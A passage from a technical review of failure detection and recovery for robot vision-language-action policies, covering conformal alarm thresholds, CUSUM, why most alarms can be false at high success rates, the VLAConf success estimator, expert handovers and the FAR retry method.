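FIPER's main results use the last option, the only one of the three without a guarantee. The other two also exceeded their targets, in a test that included successes in altered scenes, which the guarantee does not cover.

### When failures outlast every success

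A band needs a value for every step at which the robot might still be running, but successful rollouts end early. According to Rao and colleagues, developers usually extend each finished rollout by repeating its last score. If three successful calibration rollouts end at steps 12, 16 and 20 with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15, those scores determine the band at step 30, even though none of the rollouts was still running then. The band therefore doesn't reflect what a normal score at step 30 would be.

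The threshold is arbitrary once a run outlasts every calibration success, and many failures last that long. With 50 calibration successes from π0.5 on LIBERO, the longest lasted 38 or 39 replanning steps on average, while the longest tasks allowed 52. About 53% of failures outlasted every calibration success, and the share ranged from 26% to 55% across the eight simulated settings. New successes rarely last that long, so the limit on false alarms can still hold, but the arbitrary threshold makes detecting these failures less reliable.

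Rao and colleagues avoid the problem with the running sum they used to test denoising acceleration, a cumulative-sum rule known as CUSUM. If z_t is the score at step t, μ is its normal level and k is an allowance for noise, the rule computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − μ − k), starting from S_0 = 0

With μ = 1 and k = 0.1, the scores 1.0, 1.5, 0.9, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.4 give sums of 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. With a threshold of 1, the spike at the second step doesn't raise an alarm, but the three high scores in a row raise one at the sixth. The procedure for a single threshold sets this threshold from the highest sum in each successful calibration rollout, so rollouts of different lengths don't have to be aligned.

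### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee limits only false alarms. On average, at most a share α of successful rollouts will raise an alarm, provided they are exchangeable with the successful rollouts used for calibration. Rollouts are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as when they are independent attempts under the same conditions. Steps within a rollout are not exchangeable because each depends on the last, so the method treats a whole rollout as one data point.

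For the bound to hold exactly, the calibration rollouts must also play no part in building the detector. FIPER uses the same rollouts to train its novelty score and set its threshold, and Rao and colleagues estimate μ and k from the rollouts that set the CUSUM threshold, so the bound is only approximate in both cases.

The guarantee places no limit on missed failures. If failures and successes were equally long, a detector that produced random scores could satisfy it with α = 0.1 and catch only about 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their version concerns recognizing successes, not failures. Limiting missed failures requires labeled failures, which VLA-TuG's procedure uses to set its second error target.

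The guarantee also does not apply when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes that could invalidate it on a working robot, including new surroundings, different operator behavior, worn hardware and drifting sensors. New tasks can also invalidate it. When *SAFE* calibrated its detectors on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. Park and colleagues calibrate Hide-and-Seek in the same way and argue that its thresholds transfer well, because successful attempts have similar scores on familiar and new tasks. They observed this in their own tests, and an operator would have to check it again for other tasks.

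### Why most alarms can be false

*SAFE* describes a score that leaves the band as grounds for declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. With α = 0.1, it would be easy to conclude that 90% of alarms are real. But α is the share of successes that raise an alarm, while the share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the policy fails. If s is the policy's success rate, d the share of failures caught and f the share of successes with a false alarm, then

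share of alarms that are real = d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + f × s]

Rao and colleagues tested denoising acceleration with π0.5 on LIBERO. The policy succeeded in 96.3% of attempts, and the detector caught 85% of failures with a target false alarm rate of 10%. At those rates, 1,000 attempts would include 37 failures and 963 successes. The detector would raise about 31 true alarms and 96 false ones, so only about one alarm in four would be real. The table shows how the share of real alarms changes with the policy's success rate if the detector's error rates stay the same.

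| Policy's success rate | Failures per 1,000 attempts | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 340 | 60 | 85% |
| 96.3% | 37 | 31 | 96 | 25% |
| 99% | 10 | 8.5 | 99 | 8% |

As policies improve and failures become rarer, a larger share of an equally good detector's alarms are false. AUROC does not show this, because it does not depend on how common failures are. The problem gets worse if a detector can sound repeatedly in one attempt. The OpenVLA probe, for example, gave about three warnings per normal episode.

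At a 96.3% success rate, half of the alarms would be real only if the false alarm rate fell to 3.3% without any loss of detection. A stricter threshold would normally miss more failures, and a conformal guarantee at 3.3% needs at least 30 successful runs for calibration.

Alarms can be worth having even when most of them are false, if checking them is quick. Suppose each check takes a person one minute and each failure takes ten minutes to clean up. Checking all 127 alarms would take 127 minutes, and rescuing all 31 failing attempts would save 310. If only ten of the alarms came early enough for a rescue, those rescues would save 100 minutes, less than the time spent checking.

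### VLAConf: estimating the chance of success

A calibrated success probability reflects the policy's failure rate, so an operator can weigh it directly against the drawbacks of stepping in. VLAConf, by Huang and colleagues, estimates this probability in two stages from hidden states.

The first stage measures how familiar a state is, using only successful demonstrations. Its coin-flip network receives averages of the policy's image and instruction vectors, the robot's own position readings and the step number. Each step of each demonstration gets 64 random labels of +1 or −1, which the network learns to predict. Because the labels are random, the best prediction of each label for a state that occurs n times is the average of its n values. If those values are +1, +1, −1 and +1, the average is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. On average over random labels, the square is 1/n, which is 1 for a state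 seen once and 0.01 for one seen 100 times. Real states rarely repeat exactly, but the network gives similar predictions for similar states, so a large output indicates a state that was rare in the demonstrations.

The second stage turns the scores into a probability of success. VLAConf takes the average or maximum of the scores so far and applies Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction that Zollo and Zemel also used. It restricts the slope so that a less familiar state never raises the predicted probability. For π0.5, Huang and colleagues fitted the two parameters on 50 rollouts per LIBERO suite and tested on the other 450. The policy succeeded about 91% of the time, so each calibration set contained only about four or five failures.

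The table shows results for π0.5 halfway through each attempt, averaged over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. The logistic model is trained on hidden states with outcome labels, and DeepSVDD is a novelty detector trained on successful demonstrations.

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic model | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
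| DeepSVDD | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

VLAConf had the best Brier score and by far the best AUROC, although the constant forecast had a lower ECE. On a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs action tokens, VLAConf's Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.165 for Zollo and Zemel's method of averaging over reworded instructions. VLAConf was also 11 times faster.

But "halfway" again means half of the attempt's eventual length, so it comes later in failures than in successes. A network that receives the step number could use this difference to predict failure. Without that input, VLAConf's Brier score rose from 0.067 to 0.088 for π0.5 and from 0.107 to 0.166 for OpenVLA-OFT. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that a state's meaning depends on the stage of the task. This is plausible, but elapsed time alone could produce the same pattern, and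 the table has no baseline that uses only elapsed time to separate the two explanations.

VLAConf's results are much weaker before the first movement, when episode length cannot help. Its Brier scores there were 0.082 for π0.5 and 0.161 for OpenVLA-OFT. Always predicting each suite's actual success rate would have scored about 0.079 and 0.163.

VLAConf was also no better than a constant forecast on a physical Franka arm. Its Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. The robot succeeded in 48 of 50, 43 of 53 and 24 of 48 attempts, and always forecasting those success rates would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Nobody knows these rates in advance, but the comparison shows that VLAConf added little or nothing to the average success rate on each task.

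### Handing control to an expert

Huang and colleagues also tested using VLAConf to choose which attempts to help. In each of 300 LIBERO-Goal attempts by π0.5, low confidence could trigger one handover to an expert policy, which took over for up to four action chunks before π0.5 resumed control. They compared this with handing over at random or at a fixed time. Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of attempts. The table gives success rates when roughly 10%, 20% or 30% of attempts received help.

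| Handover rule | About 10% helped | About 20% helped | About 30% helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAConf | 94.7% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| DeepSVDD | 93.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Fixed time | 91.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Random | 89.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

At the lowest level of help, VLAConf gained 18 successes from 30 handovers. The 95% interval for its success rate, 92.3% to 97.0%, is above the success rate without help but overlaps the interval for handing over at a fixed time, 88.0% to 93.7%. When the level of help was near 30%, handing over at a fixed time did better than VLAConf, though those intervals overlap too.

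More help did not always lead to more success. When the expert helped in every attempt, the success rate was 92.3%, lower than when VLAConf triggered help in a tenth of them. Yet the expert working alone succeeded 97.7% of the time. Perhaps some handovers interrupted attempts that were going well, or returned control to π0.5 in an unfamiliar position.

Huang and colleagues first recorded every attempt without help, then ranked the complete recordings by their highest risk score and selected the top 10%, 20% or 30% for handover. They describe this analysis as retrospective, and a robot could not have chosen the same attempts while running because the ranking required the complete recordings. The selection did not use the outcomes, but ranking by peak score favors long recordings, which are more often failures. A stricter trial would fix the threshold in advance and apply it to new attempts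 as they happened.

### Retrying after a failure

Robots can also respond to failure without an expert. *FAR* (Failure-Aware Retry; Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot learn from a failed attempt before it tries again. FAR has no failure detector, and a retry begins when feedback from the environment or the time limit shows that the attempt has failed. The robot returns to its starting pose, but the objects stay where they are.

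FAR then looks for the actions that probably caused the failure:

1. A value network estimates how promising each state in the failed attempt was. The action chunks with the largest drops in value become negative examples.
2. For each negative example, the policy samples other chunks from the same state. FAR discards those that are too similar to the failed chunk or too far from it.
3. A second network picks the eight remaining chunks with the highest estimated value as positive examples.
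4. The policy trains for ten steps to prefer the positive examples, which takes 1.5 to 3 seconds.

If ℓ(a) is the policy's error when it removes noise from chunk a, the training loss is

−log σ(β × [ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)])

where a⁻ is the failed chunk, a⁺ is an alternative, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the policy's error is larger on the failed chunk than on the alternative, which makes the failed movement less likely next time. During the retry, FAR also adds small random changes to the actions.

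With up to five attempts in simulation, FAR raised average success by 17.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Retrying with an unchanged policy gained about 12 points, so most of the improvement came from having more attempts. On a physical arm with up to three attempts, FAR gained 11.7 points over a single attempt, equivalent to seven more successes in 60 episodes.

Hao and colleagues examined the method more closely in six of the simulated settings.

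| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 54.0% |
| FAR with failure detection during the attempt | 56.2% |
| Retry with unchanged policy | 68.3% |
| Retry with random changes only | 72.0% |
| FAR | 74.9% |

Random changes alone account for more than half of FAR's advantage over plain retrying. The differences among the last three rows are also modest compared with the standard deviations between training runs, which were two to six points.

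The real-time version of FAR treated a drop in estimated value as a sign of failure and intervened during the attempt. The robot then kept returning to places it had already been and made little further progress. Waiting for the attempt to end worked better because the alarm was noisy, and some attempts that looked bad would have recovered. This result comes from one simple detector, and waiting would be a poor choice if the robot were about to break something. All of these experiments used small diffusion policies trained for a single task, so they don't show how well FAR would work with a VLA.

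### Measuring alarms on working robots

Researchers tested these thresholds, handovers and retries in simulators and on laboratory robots. These tests can compare detectors under controlled conditions, but they cannot show how often alarms would interrupt people during months of ordinary work, or how quickly a threshold would become outdated as the robot and its surroundings changed.

False alarms are also harder to count once a robot is in use, because when a person takes over, nobody can observe whether the robot would have succeeded alone. The intervention rate therefore includes both real failures and needless interruptions. To separate them, an operator could let a random sample of flagged attempts continue where a failure would do no harm, and record how many succeed.
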